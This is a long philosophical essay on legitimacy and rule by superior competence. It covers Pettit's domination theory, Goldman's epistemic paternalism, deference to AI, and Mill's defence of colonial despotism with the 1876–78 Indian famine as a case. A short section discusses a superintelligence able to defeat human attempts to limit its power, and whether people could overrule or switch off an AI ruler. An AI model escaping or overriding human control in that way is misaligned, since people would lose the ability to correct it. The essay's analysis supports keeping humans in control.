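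The Regent has more arbitrary power than anyone else on the island, so Ingham's theory rules her out. Kolodny's verdict is less certain. The islanders' hypothetical endorsement of her laws doesn't make them her equals. But if she governs better than anyone else could, impersonal reasons may justify her office, and she might use no more discretion than those reasons require. She could also obey her own laws and explain herself in public. She can't offer the islanders equal influence, but Sharp notes that Kolodny now leaves open whether equal influence is necessary. Kolodny's earlier work made it central, so this is a surprising concession, and it leaves the theory without a firm objection to the best kind of unelected ruler.

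### Living by someone's permission

A Roman slave with an indulgent master might do as he pleased for years, but he was still a slave because the master could stop him at any time. The political philosopher Philip Pettit bases his theory of freedom on this idea, which he traces to the tradition of the Roman republic. He holds that people are unfree when they are subject to *domination*, which means that someone else has unchecked power to interfere with them, whether or not that power is used.

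In 1997 he defined domination in three parts. One agent dominates another to the extent that

1. it is able to interfere with what the other does,
2. it can do so arbitrarily, and
3. the interference would affect choices that the other could otherwise make.

Pettit (2026) explains in *Domination and Subordination* that interfering with a choice means removing, replacing or misrepresenting an option, or credibly threatening to do so. Interference is arbitrary when the agent can interfere or hold back as it likes, and nothing forces it to respect the interests of the people affected, as they themselves judge those interests. It need not be cruel or foolish. The choices that matter most are basic liberties, such as speaking, moving house and making contracts. If an employer could fire a worker for criticising the government but chooses not to, she can speak only with his permission.

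Power stops being arbitrary when people can contest it and their challenges can change the outcome, so a suggestion box that the ruler is free to ignore isn't enough. In a state, this requires elections, independent courts, a free press and the right to protest. Pettit doesn't expect everyone to get their way. If the government builds a prison next to your house, you should have good reason to think that this was just tough luck, because it would have been built there even if no official had anything against you.

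He also offers an *eyeball test*, by which people are free enough if they can look one another in the eye without good reason to fear or defer to anyone because of that person's power to interfere. The test concerns reasons, not feelings, so a slave brave enough to stare down his master still fails it. Pettit mentions Nora in Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, whose husband Torvald has power over her under the law and customs of the time. Even if Torvald meant well and regretted having this power, Nora would still depend on his goodwill.

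Elected officials and judges don't dominate citizens if the constitution constrains them and citizens share control over the system equally. The title of the office makes no difference. Lifeguards who carry out a few agreed rescue plans don't dominate anyone, but they would if they had unlimited power to decide who was fit to swim.

The Regent fails by Pettit's standard because he separates two worries about powerful people, how likely they are to interfere and the fact that they can. The islanders have no reason to fear bad laws, since she makes only laws they would endorse, but she still has the power to make others. Suppose the islanders gain the right to veto her laws by majority vote but never want to use it. Life on the island goes on as before, but on Pettit's view the islanders may have become much freer, because her laws now remain in force only as long as they allow it. Anyone who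 thinks the unused veto changes nothing important will not find his theory persuasive.

### A friendly superintelligence

In 1970, Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence, said of a future in which computers had taken control, "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." Many people who worry about *superintelligence*, an AI far more capable than humans at almost everything, hope to make it friendly, meaning that it cares about human welfare. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2023 that even a friendly superintelligence would leave humans enslaved. A dog with a kind owner may have the run of the house, but only while the owner allows it. On Pettit's definition, a friendly superintelligence would have the same power over people, who would have good reason to try to please it.

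Sparrow accepts that AI can be useful as a civil service that asks people what they want and then carries it out. But a ruler's power is compatible with people's freedom only if they can stop the ruler when its reasons fail to persuade them, and the ultimate way to stop a government is to overthrow it. Writers on superintelligence usually assume that it could defeat any human attempt to limit its power, which is why its motives worry them so much. Other AI systems might keep it in check, though they could all fail together.

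The hardest case for Sparrow is an AI that would never want to harm anyone, which he admits stretches republican ideas about freedom to their limits. He answers that people would still be at its mercy, because it could harm them if it wanted to. They would be free only if its design made it impossible for it ever to want to. Sparrow doubts that anyone could build such limits into a superintelligence, and he is unsure whether a machine with them would count as an agent. Fixing its motives permanently would also be dangerous if its idea of what is good for people were slightly wrong.

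Even if someone could build this machine, Pettit's theory does not clearly settle whether it would be people's master. If its design forced it to follow people's own judgement of their interests, its power would not be arbitrary under the 1997 definition, but people still couldn't contest anything it did. The machine would not be their master if contestation matters only as a way of keeping power in line with their interests. It would be if people must hold the control themselves, and Pettit's insistence that citizens share control of the state suggests that they must.

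### Whether every strong agent dominates

Kolodny and the philosopher Thomas Simpson object that if the capacity to interfere is enough for domination, nobody is ever free. Your neighbours could overpower you if they all decided to, and a public strong enough to restrain the state could also overpower any one citizen.

Pettit replies that a group that could form and dominate you is different from one that already exists. Neighbours who have never thought of ganging up on you are not yet an agent with power over you. By contrast, hostile racists in a café do dominate a customer they despise if each knows that the others would back him up. Pettit compares the public to drivers, who avoid collisions together by following the rules of the road but have no shared plan for attacking cyclists. Kolodny answers that the public could stop restraining the state and let it attack people. Pettit thinks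 this is a mistake, because having a plan for restraining the state does not mean having a plan to stop restraining it.

This is a reasonable defence, but it makes people's freedom depend on others not noticing what they could do together. Pettit accepts that they may well notice. *Preserving Republican Freedom*, which he wrote with Frank Lovett in 2019, says that institutions should make freedom from domination as likely as possible.

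An army is already organised, so that case needs a different answer. Pettit doesn't require perfect protection, and law and social norms may be enough to restrain the powerful. A general who wants to seize power also depends on soldiers who may refuse to follow. A superintelligence that needed nobody's cooperation would lack that restraint, so the objection is weaker against Sparrow's argument than against Pettit's account of ordinary life. But Sparrow's reasoning also implies that a superintelligence would dominate people even if it never governed or interfered with anyone, which is harder to believe.

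### Whether good decisions are enough

Arneson, who thinks that only results can justify power over others, can ask what the islanders have lost under the Regent. Suppose that replacing her with an elected council would lead to fifty more children dying each year. Those children's parents would have a serious complaint against the council, whereas the islanders' complaint against the Regent is that each of them lacks a tiny share of power over everyone else. An instrumentalist can also say that the unused veto is valuable only if the Regent might go wrong. Real rulers do go wrong, and people who have lived under them may find it hard to imagine one who never would.

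Sharp, who is sympathetic to Kolodny, also asks what interest the claim against inferiority protects. Kolodny bases people's claims to better lives on a familiar interest in flourishing, but he doesn't identify an interest behind this claim. Kolodny's main argument for it is that many common convictions, such as the belief that discrimination is wrong, can't be explained without it. In one of his examples, the law announces harsher punishments for assaulting white people than for assaulting black people, but both punishments deter equally well. So black people are just as safe as white people, yet the law seems to wrong them.

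An instrumentalist could count the insult as a bad result, but would then have to accept equal standing as one of the results by which people should judge a government. This helps the egalitarian by showing that the Regent's record on health and taxes isn't all that matters, but it doesn't show that equal standing is worth fifty lives a year.

### A ruler that is not a person

If a machine replaced the Regent and governed just as well, Kolodny's objection might no longer apply. He holds that only natural individuals can be superior or inferior to one another, and that ranking a person below a collective body is a kind of category mistake. This view is hard to square with colonial rule, where part of the wrong seems to lie in an unequal association between whole peoples, though Kolodny can say that individual colonists were the superiors. He could similarly object to anyone who owned the machine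 or gave it instructions, but if nobody did, the islanders would have no human superior. According to Pettit, Kolodny allows that subjection to an alien power may also be objectionable, but considers inferiority to another person the more obvious evil.

Christiano's argument still partly applies if the ruler is a machine. If the machine gave nobody a vote, no islander could complain that a neighbour's judgement counted for more than theirs. But Christiano also thinks that people have a fundamental interest in having their own judgements respected when they disagree about justice, and the machine would disregard everyone's judgements. If the machine had interests and as much at stake as everyone else, public equality would seem to entitle it to only one vote.

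Pettit's objection applies directly to the machine, because on his account any agent that knows it has the power to interfere can dominate. He counts a system as an agent if it can reliably achieve its goals in varying circumstances, guided by its representations of the world. An AI capable of governing an island would meet that standard. The islanders could answer the objection by gaining an effective way to overrule the machine or switch it off. If each had an equal say in when to use it, this would also largely satisfy Christiano.

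## Goldman on controlling information for people's own good

An expert who gives no orders can still influence what people do by controlling what they find out. If the machine on the island kept only the power to edit the newspapers, the islanders would make their own laws, but based only on what it let them read. In 1991 the philosopher Alvin Goldman argued in *Epistemic Paternalism: Communication Control in Law and Society* that this kind of control is sometimes justified. The paper introduced the term *epistemic paternalism* for interfering with people's inquiry, without consulting them, so that they form truer beliefs.

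### A rule that courts break on purpose

People should generally take account of all their evidence, and collect more when doing so takes almost no effort or expense. Goldman considers a similar rule for anyone who controls what others learn. If one person is about to make up her mind on a question, and another controls the evidence she will see, then from a purely epistemic point of view he should give her all the relevant evidence he can supply with negligible effort or expense. This sets aside non-epistemic reasons for withholding evidence, such as discouraging illegal police searches.

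American courts deliberately break this rule. The Federal Rules of Evidence, which Congress passed in 1975, allow or require judges to keep some relevant evidence from jurors who would probably misjudge it. Such evidence includes a defendant's criminal record, a withdrawn guilty plea, and hearsay, a witness's report of what somebody else said outside court. In a passage that Joly Chock and Matheson quote in *Silencing, Epistemic Injustice, and Epistemic Paternalism*, Goldman says that such rules protect jurors from their own "folly", as parents keep dangerous toys away from children.

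Hiding a truth can make a belief more accurate, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the other evidence in a burglary trial makes the defendant 30 percent likely to be guilty, and his previous conviction ought to double the odds. A perfect reasoner who heard about the conviction would put the chance of guilt at 46 percent. Real jurors might multiply the odds by ten and arrive at 81 percent, which is 35 points too high. If the judge excludes the conviction, they stay at 30 percent, which is 16 points too low. But if hearing about it would only have led them to triple the odds, they would have reached 56 percent, only 10 points too high, and excluding it would make their belief less accurate.

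Goldman's argument depends on how badly people misjudge a particular kind of evidence. Social scientists have found that juries struggle with some kinds of evidence, but they haven't found that juries are incompetent in general. Legal theorists also disagree about how much evidence courts should exclude. Lee contrasts Jeremy Bentham, who wanted courts to admit as much evidence as possible, with Mirjan Damaška, who emphasised the limits of people's ability to reason about it.

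Goldman finds the same practice outside the courts. Jackson's *What's Epistemic about Epistemic Paternalism?* quotes Goldman's remark that health classes don't give "equal time to drug pushers". Schools also leave creationism out of the curriculum, although Goldman admits that constitutional limits on religion in public schools complicate this example. Laws against deceptive advertising keep buyers from believing false claims about products they can't easily check themselves. These laws are easier to defend than the rules of evidence because, as Joly Chock and Matheson point out, they keep out falsehoods, while a judge who hides a criminal record withholds a truth.

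### How to judge the controller

Goldman assesses all these practices by whether people end up with true beliefs, which he calls "good veritistic outcomes" (quoted in Pritchard 2013, *Epistemic paternalism and epistemic value*). His *Foundations of social epistemics* applies the same standard to social procedures in general, and rejects relativism, consensus and what he calls "expertism" as alternatives. A school board defending its curriculum therefore has to show that pupils taught this way believe more truths and fewer falsehoods, not just that experts approve of it.

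Goldman lists five factors that affect the result:

1. the characteristics of the controller
2. the characteristics of the speakers who want to reach the audience
3. how the controller chooses among speakers or messages
4. the characteristics of the audience
5. whether other channels deal with the same topic.

In a trial, a trained judge controls the information by applying published rules, the speakers include lawyers trying to win, and the jurors have little experience of weighing such evidence. Jurors are also not supposed to investigate the case themselves, so the judge's decisions largely determine what they know about it. A pupil whose teacher leaves out creationism, however, can read about it at home, which makes the school's control less effective but also less harmful if the school is wrong.

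Goldman adds that people should control information only if there are good grounds for thinking they are experts. According to *Epistemic Paternalism* (Bernal and Axtell, 2020), he also accepts that the controller's power, the scope of the control and the rights of citizens all limit what control is legitimate.

### Whether filtering is a way of ruling

Goldman's position doesn't commit the expert/boss fallacy. A judge who excludes a criminal record doesn't tell the jurors how to vote, and they may acquit a man she believes is guilty. Her right to exclude the record comes from her legal office, not from knowing more than the jurors do, and a higher court may review how she uses it. The law gives judges this power partly because of their expertise, but expertise alone isn't enough. A professor in the public gallery might understand jurors' mistakes far better than the judge does, and he still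 couldn't exclude anything.

People who are left to make a decision don't always control it, though. In the burglary trial, a judge who could predict the jurors' reactions would be choosing whether they thought guilt unlikely or probable. If she chose according to the verdict she wanted, the jurors would still vote, but she would have much of the power over the outcome.

In *On Epistemic Domination* (Blog of the APA, 2025), the philosopher Keith Harris calls this kind of imbalance *epistemic domination*. It occurs when one party can control the evidence available to another, but not vice versa. As in Pettit's theory of freedom, the capacity is enough, even if nobody uses it. But Harris doesn't treat epistemic domination as wrong in itself. Parents have it over young children, and some of it is almost unavoidable, since researchers control much of the public's evidence about their own fields.

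Courts limit the danger because the lawyers on both sides usually know what the judge has excluded and can object, and because the control covers only one case and ends with the verdict. A government that filtered the news would face much weaker limits. Citizens could still vote, but the government would control the evidence about whether it deserved to stay in office, and they could not remove it for failures they never heard about. A right to filter the news would therefore amount to a large part of a right to rule. The philosopher Robert Simpson (2022), in *Norms of Inquiry, Student-Led Learning, and Epistemic Paternalism*, adds that an apparatus for controlling information would attract people who wanted to abuse it, even if its founders meant well.

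Heavy-handed control can also fail because, as Harris observes, obvious censorship makes people suspicious and sends them looking for other sources. Some governments therefore prefer to make unwelcome information inconvenient to find, or to distract people from it. These methods may be more worrying than a ban, because people who don't notice the control have no reason to resist it.

### Whose good it serves

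Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij defended epistemic paternalism in a 2013 book. He argues that it is justified if it meets two conditions. Under the *burden-of-proof condition*, the available evidence must make it highly likely that everyone affected will benefit epistemically. Under the *alignment condition*, the interferer's other reasons, including moral ones, must not count against interfering. Joly Chock and Matheson think that the rules of evidence meet both conditions, because jurors are prone to known errors and morality also requires a fair trial.

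Under the alignment condition, the interferer doesn't have to weigh truth against other values. But the condition may be very hard to satisfy, because almost any interference seems to infringe someone's autonomy, which looks like a moral reason against it. Ahlstrom-Vij replies that interference can support autonomy by making it easier to form beliefs in an informed way. That is plausible for jurors who know that the court is withholding some evidence, but less so for people who don't know that anyone is choosing what they see.

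Jackson doubts that "without consulting them" belongs in the definition. If a teacher asks her students whether she may hide one side of a debate, they say no, and she hides it anyway, she has consulted them but is still being paternalistic. Jackson would require that the people affected didn't consent, and that the interference was intentional and significant. Without some such limit, a philosopher whose book changes a stranger's mind might count as a paternalist. Interference also covers more than withholding evidence. A doctor can interfere by telling a patient something he asked not to know, or by choosing which facts he hears first.

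Jackson also questions whether the judge's main concern is what the jurors believe. If false beliefs led juries to convict the guilty and free the innocent, a judge would probably have little interest in correcting them. Pritchard notes, as Goldman did, that defendants benefit from the rules more than jurors do. The jury case is therefore an awkward model for controlling information for people's *own* good, since the rules mainly protect defendants from jurors' mistakes.

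An epistocrat might appeal to this, because voters' mistakes also affect other people. Brennan used bad juries to argue for excluding incompetent voters, and someone could use the rules of evidence to argue for controlling what voters hear instead. But that proposal would no longer be paternalistic, and it would have to address the problem that governments could filter evidence about themselves.

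Bullock, in *Knowing and Not-knowing for your own good*, asks why we should interfere with people to make their beliefs more accurate. If the reason is that accurate beliefs improve people's lives, epistemic paternalism is just ordinary paternalism, and the same reasoning sometimes supports making people's beliefs less accurate. A government could exaggerate the dangers of marijuana to keep people off it, and a doctor could pass off sugar pills as medicine. Even if truth has value apart from well-being, Bullock thinks it implausible that this value could justify interfering with a competent adult. Few people, for example, would want to make anyone learn for their own good that 60,817 people watched a certain Australian football match in September 1998, a fact Simpson uses for a related purpose.

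Goldman's supporters could accept that epistemic paternalism is a form of ordinary paternalism. They could then no longer claim a distinct justification for it, and would have to defend overriding competent adults as any hard paternalist does. This might still be easier than defending forced surgery, since hiding a misleading book usually interferes with people much less.

### Why expertise is not enough

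Croce (2018), in *Epistemic paternalism and the service conception of epistemic authority*, rejects Goldman's view that whoever controls the information must be an expert. In one example, a brilliant but distracted mathematician advises her student Joseph to work through a famous solved problem as if it were still open, so that he will understand it properly. A week later she sees him working on it and blurts out the solution. She is clearly an expert and means to help, but she spoils the exercise because she pays no attention to what he needs.

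In another example, Emma and Frank are choosing among job applicants, and Emma has noticed that Frank is biased against women. She gives him CVs with the names removed, without telling him why, and he judges the applicants better. Emma is better placed only because she can see Frank's bias; she has no more expertise in recruitment than he does. Croce concludes that a good interferer must know better in the relevant respect, be sensitive to the other person's needs, and be able to weigh the benefit against other considerations. If Frank were so suspicious that the trick would destroy his trust in his colleagues, Emma should not use it.

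Croce's examples show that knowing a subject is different from knowing what would help someone else understand it. It is much easier to learn what would help a student or a colleague understand a subject than what would help a whole population.

Simpson uses a similar point to argue against extending information control far beyond trials. Suppose a well-read stranger in a library hides an unreliable book about the Vietnam War from a woman who has come to learn about the war. This may help her at first. But as she reads, her interest may shift to wartime Saigon or the battles her father fought in, and the hidden book may be a good introduction to those topics despite its faults. The stranger could learn of this shift by asking her, but then he would be helping her with her cooperation, not controlling her inquiry. A trial avoids this problem because the court has already fixed the question.

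### How hidden evidence distorts other beliefs

Joshi (2025), in *Science Communication, Paternalism, and Spillovers*, sets autonomy aside and argues that people who control information will often fail by their own standard. His main example is a murder mystery. Wadsworth has killed Green, who had discovered Wadsworth's insurance fraud. Mustard knows who did it and wants to convince Peacock. He worries that she will suspect Scarlett, whose divorce from Green was bitter, so he doesn't tell her that someone saw Scarlett leaving the mansion on the evening of the murder. Peacock correctly concludes that Wadsworth is the murderer.

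But Peacock knows, and Mustard doesn't, that Scarlett works in insurance and has large gambling debts. If Peacock had heard about the sighting, she would have realised that Scarlett was involved in the fraud. Joshi calls this effect, in which protecting one true belief prevents another, an *epistemic spillover*, by analogy with the pollution that a factory imposes on people who never bought its products. The harm may also spread to other people. If Peacock has nothing to tell the police about Scarlett and a court convicts an innocent woman, Mustard is partly responsible.

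To avoid spillovers, a controller must understand every subject the evidence bears on, as well as the one he is worried about. Few experts know that much outside their own field. Linus Pauling won a Nobel Prize in chemistry and then claimed, without good evidence, that high doses of vitamin C could cure cancer. Public policy makes this harder because it draws on so many fields. Suppose a campaigner talks only about the green jobs that new laws would create, and this persuades a sceptical conservative that humans are causing climate change. The conservative now has a true belief about the climate, but she may also believe, falsely, that the laws will cost nothing.

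The controller must also know what his audience already knows, since this affects how they interpret new evidence. People are often wrong about this in politics. Studies in the United States have found that partisans overestimate how extreme their opponents are, and that people who are more active in politics make larger errors. The people most eager to correct others' beliefs may therefore be especially bad at predicting the effects of doing so.

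Spillovers could also be good, since hiding a misleading fact might prevent mistakes about several questions at once. Joshi answers that most people judge most evidence fairly well, so losing some will usually do harm. This seems right in general, but less convincing where people are bad at judging a whole subject, and Joshi accepts that an expert could safely withhold evidence whose effects stayed within her own field. He also accepts the rules of evidence, because a jury's false beliefs about other matters are unimportant compared with whether it convicts the right person.

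For public policy, he suggests that experts disclose the misleading evidence and explain that researchers have already taken it into account. This relies on the experts' claim to be believed and withholds no evidence, so people who know something the experts don't can still use the evidence.

### Deferring to an AI

An AI system with expertise in many fields might avoid Pauling's mistake, though it would still need to know what each person already believed. Even if it hides nothing, its users have to decide how much weight to give its judgement. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, uses the term *artificial epistemic authorities* for systems much better placed than their users to find the truth in some field. Well-tested programs for reading medical scans come close to fitting this description.

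According to *AI preemptionism*, users should replace their own reasons for belief with the verdict of a more reliable AI system. The argument extends Raz's idea of pre-emption from actions to beliefs, since users who mix in their own less reliable judgement would make more mistakes. The rival *total evidence view* treats the verdict as one piece of evidence, perhaps a very strong one, to weigh with everything else the user knows.

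Suppose a program reads a certain kind of scan correctly 95 percent of the time and a doctor 80 percent of the time, and their errors are independent. When they agree, they are right almost 99 percent of the time. When they disagree, the program is right about 83 percent of the time, so the doctor should side with it whether or not she gives her own reading any weight. But if she discards her reading, as preemptionism recommends, she will be 95 percent confident in every case and will miss the information that could show her which results are doubtful enough to justify another test.

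Lange prefers the total evidence view, partly because preemptionism encourages people to trust AI too much. A doctor impressed by a program's record may assume that it has considered everything she knows. If she sets aside her own reasons and accepts an unexplained verdict, she has nothing to check it against, and after years of this she may lose the skill to notice a mistake. Many AI systems now explain their answers at length, so the worry about unexplained verdicts applies less widely than it did, but a convincing explanation may not be the real basis for the answer.

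In Lange's version, the user should normally defer, but should withhold or reconsider deference if

- the question falls outside the field in which people have tested the system,
- there is evidence of bias or repeated errors,
- an equally reliable human or AI disagrees, or
- the user has relevant evidence that the system probably did not consider.

For example, a doctor who knows that a shadow on the scan comes from an old injury may have good reason to overrule a program that analyzed only the image. In ordinary cases, this version is closer to preemptionism than its name suggests, because the user defers unless one of the exceptions applies. Lange also thought few existing systems qualified as authorities, because an authority needs a sustained record of accuracy, continuing checks and a way for users to detect failures. AI has become much more capable since then, but greater capability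 doesn't automatically bring those checks.

Neither view gives an AI practical authority, because both concern only what the doctor should believe. Even if the program recommends removing a tumour and the doctor has excellent reason to think it is right, the patient can refuse, as he could refuse a surgeon's recommendation.

A doctor who ignores a reliable program for no good reason may be negligent, but the person she wrongs is the patient. If a hospital ordered its doctors to follow the program, they might have a duty to do so. That duty would come from the hospital's authority over its staff and would end if the hospital withdrew the order, even if the program remained just as accurate.

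## The colonial claim to rule by superior competence

Nineteenth-century European empires claimed, in effect, that they had authority over the peoples they ruled because they knew more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Colonialism* defines colonialism as a practice of domination in which one people subjugates another, and notes that its conflict with liberal ideals became especially acute in that century. Liberals could try to reconcile the two by appealing to superior competence and saying that freedom was for people who already knew how to use it.

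### Mill's argument for despotism

Mill defended this position even though he otherwise opposed ruling people for their own good. In *On Liberty* (1859), he argues that nobody may coerce an adult merely for that adult's own benefit, a principle that protects the man who refuses to let a surgeon remove his foot. But he makes an exception for societies he considers backward. He writes that "despotism is a legitimate mode of government in dealing with barbarians", provided that it aims to improve them and actually does so.

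Two years later he applied the exception to India in a chapter of *Considerations on Representative Government*, the book that also proposed plural voting. Taken together, *On Liberty* and the chapter, *Of the Government of Dependencies by a Free State*, make three claims:

1. **The gap.** Some peoples can govern themselves through elected representatives and others can't yet. Mill puts Canada and Australia in the first class and says that India is "still at a great distance" from it.
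2. **The purpose.** Foreign rule over an unready people is legitimate if it does more than any other government would to help them advance. Rulers who don't even aim at this are "selfish usurpers".
3. **The end.** Compulsion for people's own good loses its justification once they are "capable of being improved by free and equal discussion".

Mill also needed a reason for the despot to be foreign. He thought a country ruled by its own despots would get a good one only by rare accident, while a more advanced people ought to be able to supply good rulers all the time.

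This argument is more careful than the authority tenet that Estlund attacks, because Mill requires more of rulers than superior knowledge. They must also use that knowledge for the benefit of the ruled, succeed in improving them, and eventually give up power. But he lets the rulers decide whether they have met these conditions. He thought England ought to let Canada leave if Canadians deliberately chose to, whereas the chapter gives Indians no part in deciding when India is ready.

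Few people now accept Mill's conclusion about India, but there are three explanations of where the argument for it failed. The first is that its factual premise was false, because the British understood India much less well than they supposed. The second is that the British were unfit to hold such power, because they judged their own qualifications to rule and profited from judging themselves qualified. The third is that the inference was invalid, because even a real gap in competence would have given Britain no right to rule. All three may be correct, but only the third would also apply to a ruler who was both knowledgeable and impartial.

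### Whether the rulers knew better

Mill supplies much of the evidence against his own premise. He says foreigners "do not feel with the people" they govern, and that they learn slowly and imperfectly what a local person of average practical ability knows almost by instinct. They depend on local informants without knowing whom to trust, and they tend to trust the most servile. His example is a proposal to teach the Bible in Indian government schools to pupils who wanted it, or whose parents did. The English thought this perfectly fair. Mill expected Hindu parents to see it as a plan to convert their children, and thought no evidence would persuade them otherwise.

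Mill's remedy was professional training. He thought a cabinet minister in London was about the worst possible ruler for India, because the minister would be thinking about English politics and would leave office before he had learned the subject. Mill preferred a permanent body of officials who went out young, started at the bottom and rose by proving themselves. He believed the East India Company, the trading company that governed much of India until the British state took over in 1858, had come close to this.

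The famine of 1876–78 shows how such officials could perform. It followed a severe crop failure on the Deccan plateau, and by the government's own estimate at least five million people died of starvation and disease. Early in 1877 the government of India sent Sir Richard Temple to southern India to cut the cost of relief. Temple had joined the Company's service about thirty years earlier and was the sort of trained specialist Mill wanted. He reduced the number of people on relief and set a man's daily wage on the relief works at one pound of grain plus one anna, a small coin.

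*Inaccurate Conceptions* (Hall-Matthews, 2008) describes the dispute that followed between Temple and an army surgeon, W. R. Cornish. Cornish had published a study of diets in southern India and written the report on the 1871 census of Madras. He argued that a labourer needed at least a pound and a half of grain, along with vegetables and some protein. Madras later raised the ration partway towards his figure. The two men also disagreed about how many people had died.

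So the British did have someone who knew roughly how much food a labourer needed, but he ranked well below Temple. This is a problem for Mill's remedy, because training had produced expertise without ensuring that the people in charge would listen to it. Some officials seem to have known very little. An Indian newspaper criticised one in Poona for denying that the famine was serious when he had not left his bungalow.

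Officials could misjudge the people as well as the harvest. Himal's *The imperial roots of hunger* quotes a British official who wrote to *The Times* in 1900, during a later famine, about the difficulty of choosing who should get free food. He believed that many applicants had "starved themselves into a state of emaciation" to avoid working for it. This is one man's letter, but other officials had long worried that relief would attract people who weren't in distress.

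#### A defence that gives up the premise

Historians disagree about why so many people died in the famines of this period. The economic historian Tirthankar Roy thinks that many of his colleagues blame colonial politics too much. In *Were Indian Famines 'Natural' Or 'Manmade'?* (2016), Roy points out that the famines of the last quarter of the century wiped out almost all of India's natural population growth in those years. He asks why, if colonialism caused the famines, they mostly stopped about thirty years before it ended, and answers that the state gradually acquired better statistics and science. In *Colonialism and Indian Famines* (Developing Economics, 2023), a reply to critics, he lists what held back relief in the 1870s: poor and distorted information, too little money, conflict among the parties involved and limited knowledge of what caused famines.

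Roy's question is less damaging to his opponents than it looks, because a colonial government can change its policies without ceasing to be colonial. Even if he is right, his account clears the officials of wilful neglect but undermines their claim to competence. A government that lacked the information to foresee a famine, and didn't understand its causes, could not credibly claim to rule India by virtue of its competence.

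A defender of the empire could answer that the claim was comparative, and that Indian rulers would have done no better. The famine doesn't refute this. Even *Colonialism and the Indian Famines* (Developing Economics, 2023), which criticises Roy, accepts that famines before British rule came from a mixture of natural disasters, wars and poor policy. But events after independence give some evidence against the defence. According to Roy, food ran dangerously short in 1966 and 1972 but deaths from starvation were limited, whereas the Bengal famine of 1943, under British rule, was the worst of the century. Independent India also had better transport and more food available to buy abroad, so the difference may not be due to self-government alone, but it is still hard to maintain that Indians were incapable of the task.

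### Judges in their own case

Ignorance doesn't fully explain what Temple did in 1877, because three years earlier he had run a lavish relief program in Bihar. Few people died there, and he was heavily criticized for spending too much. The later famine covered a much larger area, so the same policy would have cost far more. But Temple knew from experience that generous relief could keep people alive. In 1877 his task was to save money, and after he did, the government promoted him to governor of Bombay.

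As governor, Temple wrote the official minutes on the famine in his own province and its death toll. Hall-Matthews shows that Indian newspapers used the government's respect for statistics against it. In April 1877, one praised Cornish because his published opinions supported charges of inadequate relief that Indians could not otherwise prove. The starving could not vote Temple out, and they needed a British surgeon's support for their complaints to be taken seriously. Sen's observation about famines and elections suggests how much difference a vote might have made.

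The government also investigated itself. A commission it appointed reported in 1880 that India's devastating famines could all be traced to drought, though two members dissented on parts of the commission's advice about relief. The inquiry led to a permanent relief system and more spending on irrigation, but the finding that weather was the main cause came from people the government had chosen.

Other historians put much more weight on the rulers' interests and beliefs. Mike Davis blames the mass deaths of the late nineteenth century on imperial governments' commitment to capitalist ideology, though Hall-Matthews thinks he is wrong to attribute the famine policy to the viceroy, Lord Lytton. According to *On the mortality crises in India under British rule*, on Jason Hickel's website, British tariffs undermined Indian manufacturing while food and raw materials flowed to England. It cites the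 Indian economist Romesh Dutt's 1902 estimate that the goods leaving India each year could have met the nutritional needs of 25 million people. The estimate shows that Britain had a large stake in how India was run, though the food might not have reached the hungry if it had stayed.

Mill warned that one people might keep another as "a human-cattle farm", and wrote that British settlers in India regarded the simplest protection of Indians against them as an injury. He called responsibility to the governed "the greatest of all securities for good government", and admitted that Indians didn't have it. He thought the East India Company had largely made up for this, because its officials had "no duty to perform except to the governed" and could make very little profit from governing badly. But Mill had worked for the Company for thirty-five years, so even if he was sincere, he was poorly placed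 to judge it.

Britain had an interest in judging itself more competent to govern India, which is a reason to distrust that judgment but doesn't prove it wrong. A surgeon who is paid for each operation may be right that a patient needs one. But the patient can ask a second surgeon and then refuse, whereas Indians could neither seek a second judgment nor refuse British rule.

#### Conquest without the excuse

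In *The Fundamental Wrong of Colonialism*, the philosophers Agrawal and Buchanan (2025) argue that the basic injustice was treating the colonized as unable to manage their own affairs, which made it easier to exploit them economically and humiliate them. If they are right, Mill's premise was mistaken about India, and believing it also wronged Indians.

Weltman (2026), in *What Is (Fundamentally or Per Se) Wrong with Colonialism*, replies that some terrible colonial ventures began without any such belief. When James I of England chartered colonies in Virginia, he claimed a fifth of the gold and silver they mined. The charter called the inhabitants "Infidels and Savages", but it also provided for a coinage for trading with them, which implies that they could look after their own interests in a bargain. Japan colonized Korea partly to protect itself by controlling the surrounding region. These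 cases count against the idea that one belief lay behind every colony. They also suggest that governments wanted colonies for reasons unconnected with competence, which is a reason to be suspicious when a government that already holds a territory claims that its inhabitants can't run it.

### Whether a real gap would have been enough

Ypi (2013), in *What's Wrong with Colonialism*, denies that a better informed and less greedy empire would have had the right to rule that Britain lacked. An admirer of Mill could accept everything said so far and still believe that it would. Ypi considers the massacres, the slavery and the theft horrifying, but sets them aside to ask what would be wrong with even a benign colonial government.

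She answers that colonialism creates a political association that denies its members "equal and reciprocal terms of cooperation". People lack equal terms if they had no say in setting up the association, or if its rules give them a lesser position. Historical colonies generally failed in both respects. A benevolent empire could improve its rules, but if it imposed them by conquest, it would still have denied the conquered any part in deciding whether and how to join.

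Ypi compares this to forced marriage. Suppose your parents have married you to a man who drinks and bullies you. They come to regret it, end the marriage and force you to marry someone richer, kinder and more sophisticated. You had no say in either marriage, and Ypi thinks the second is no less wrong in that respect. The example works well against Mill because it grants that the second husband is an improvement.

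She avoids the expected objection that the British had simply taken land that belonged to Indians, partly because a popular theory of territory can be used to revive Mill's argument. On that theory, a government has a right to its territory because it secures justice there. A people whose institutions fail to secure justice would then have no such right, and a more competent power could apparently take over. The theory therefore can't always rule out colonialism with a civilizing mission.

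Mill could reply that equal terms are impossible with people who can't yet keep an agreement. In another essay, which Ypi quotes, he said that barbarians could not be relied on to observe rules because their minds were "not capable of so great an effort". The Company's history makes this hard to believe. Ypi describes how the Company worked alongside Indian authorities for more than two centuries and relied on their agreement to its trading posts, privileges and monopolies. It is odd to treat people as competent to grant a monopoly but not to discuss the terms on which they will be governed.

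The parties to such agreements may really have differed in knowledge. Ypi follows Immanuel Kant, who held that settlers could acquire land from its inhabitants only by a contract that did not exploit their ignorance. On Kant's view, knowing more gives one side an additional duty to be honest but no additional power. The Treaty of Waitangi, which brought New Zealand under British rule in 1840, seems to fail Kant's test. In the English text, the Maori chiefs gave up all the powers of sovereignty, but in the Maori text they gave up the government of their land and kept the full exercise of their chieftainship, which they understood as something close to sovereignty.

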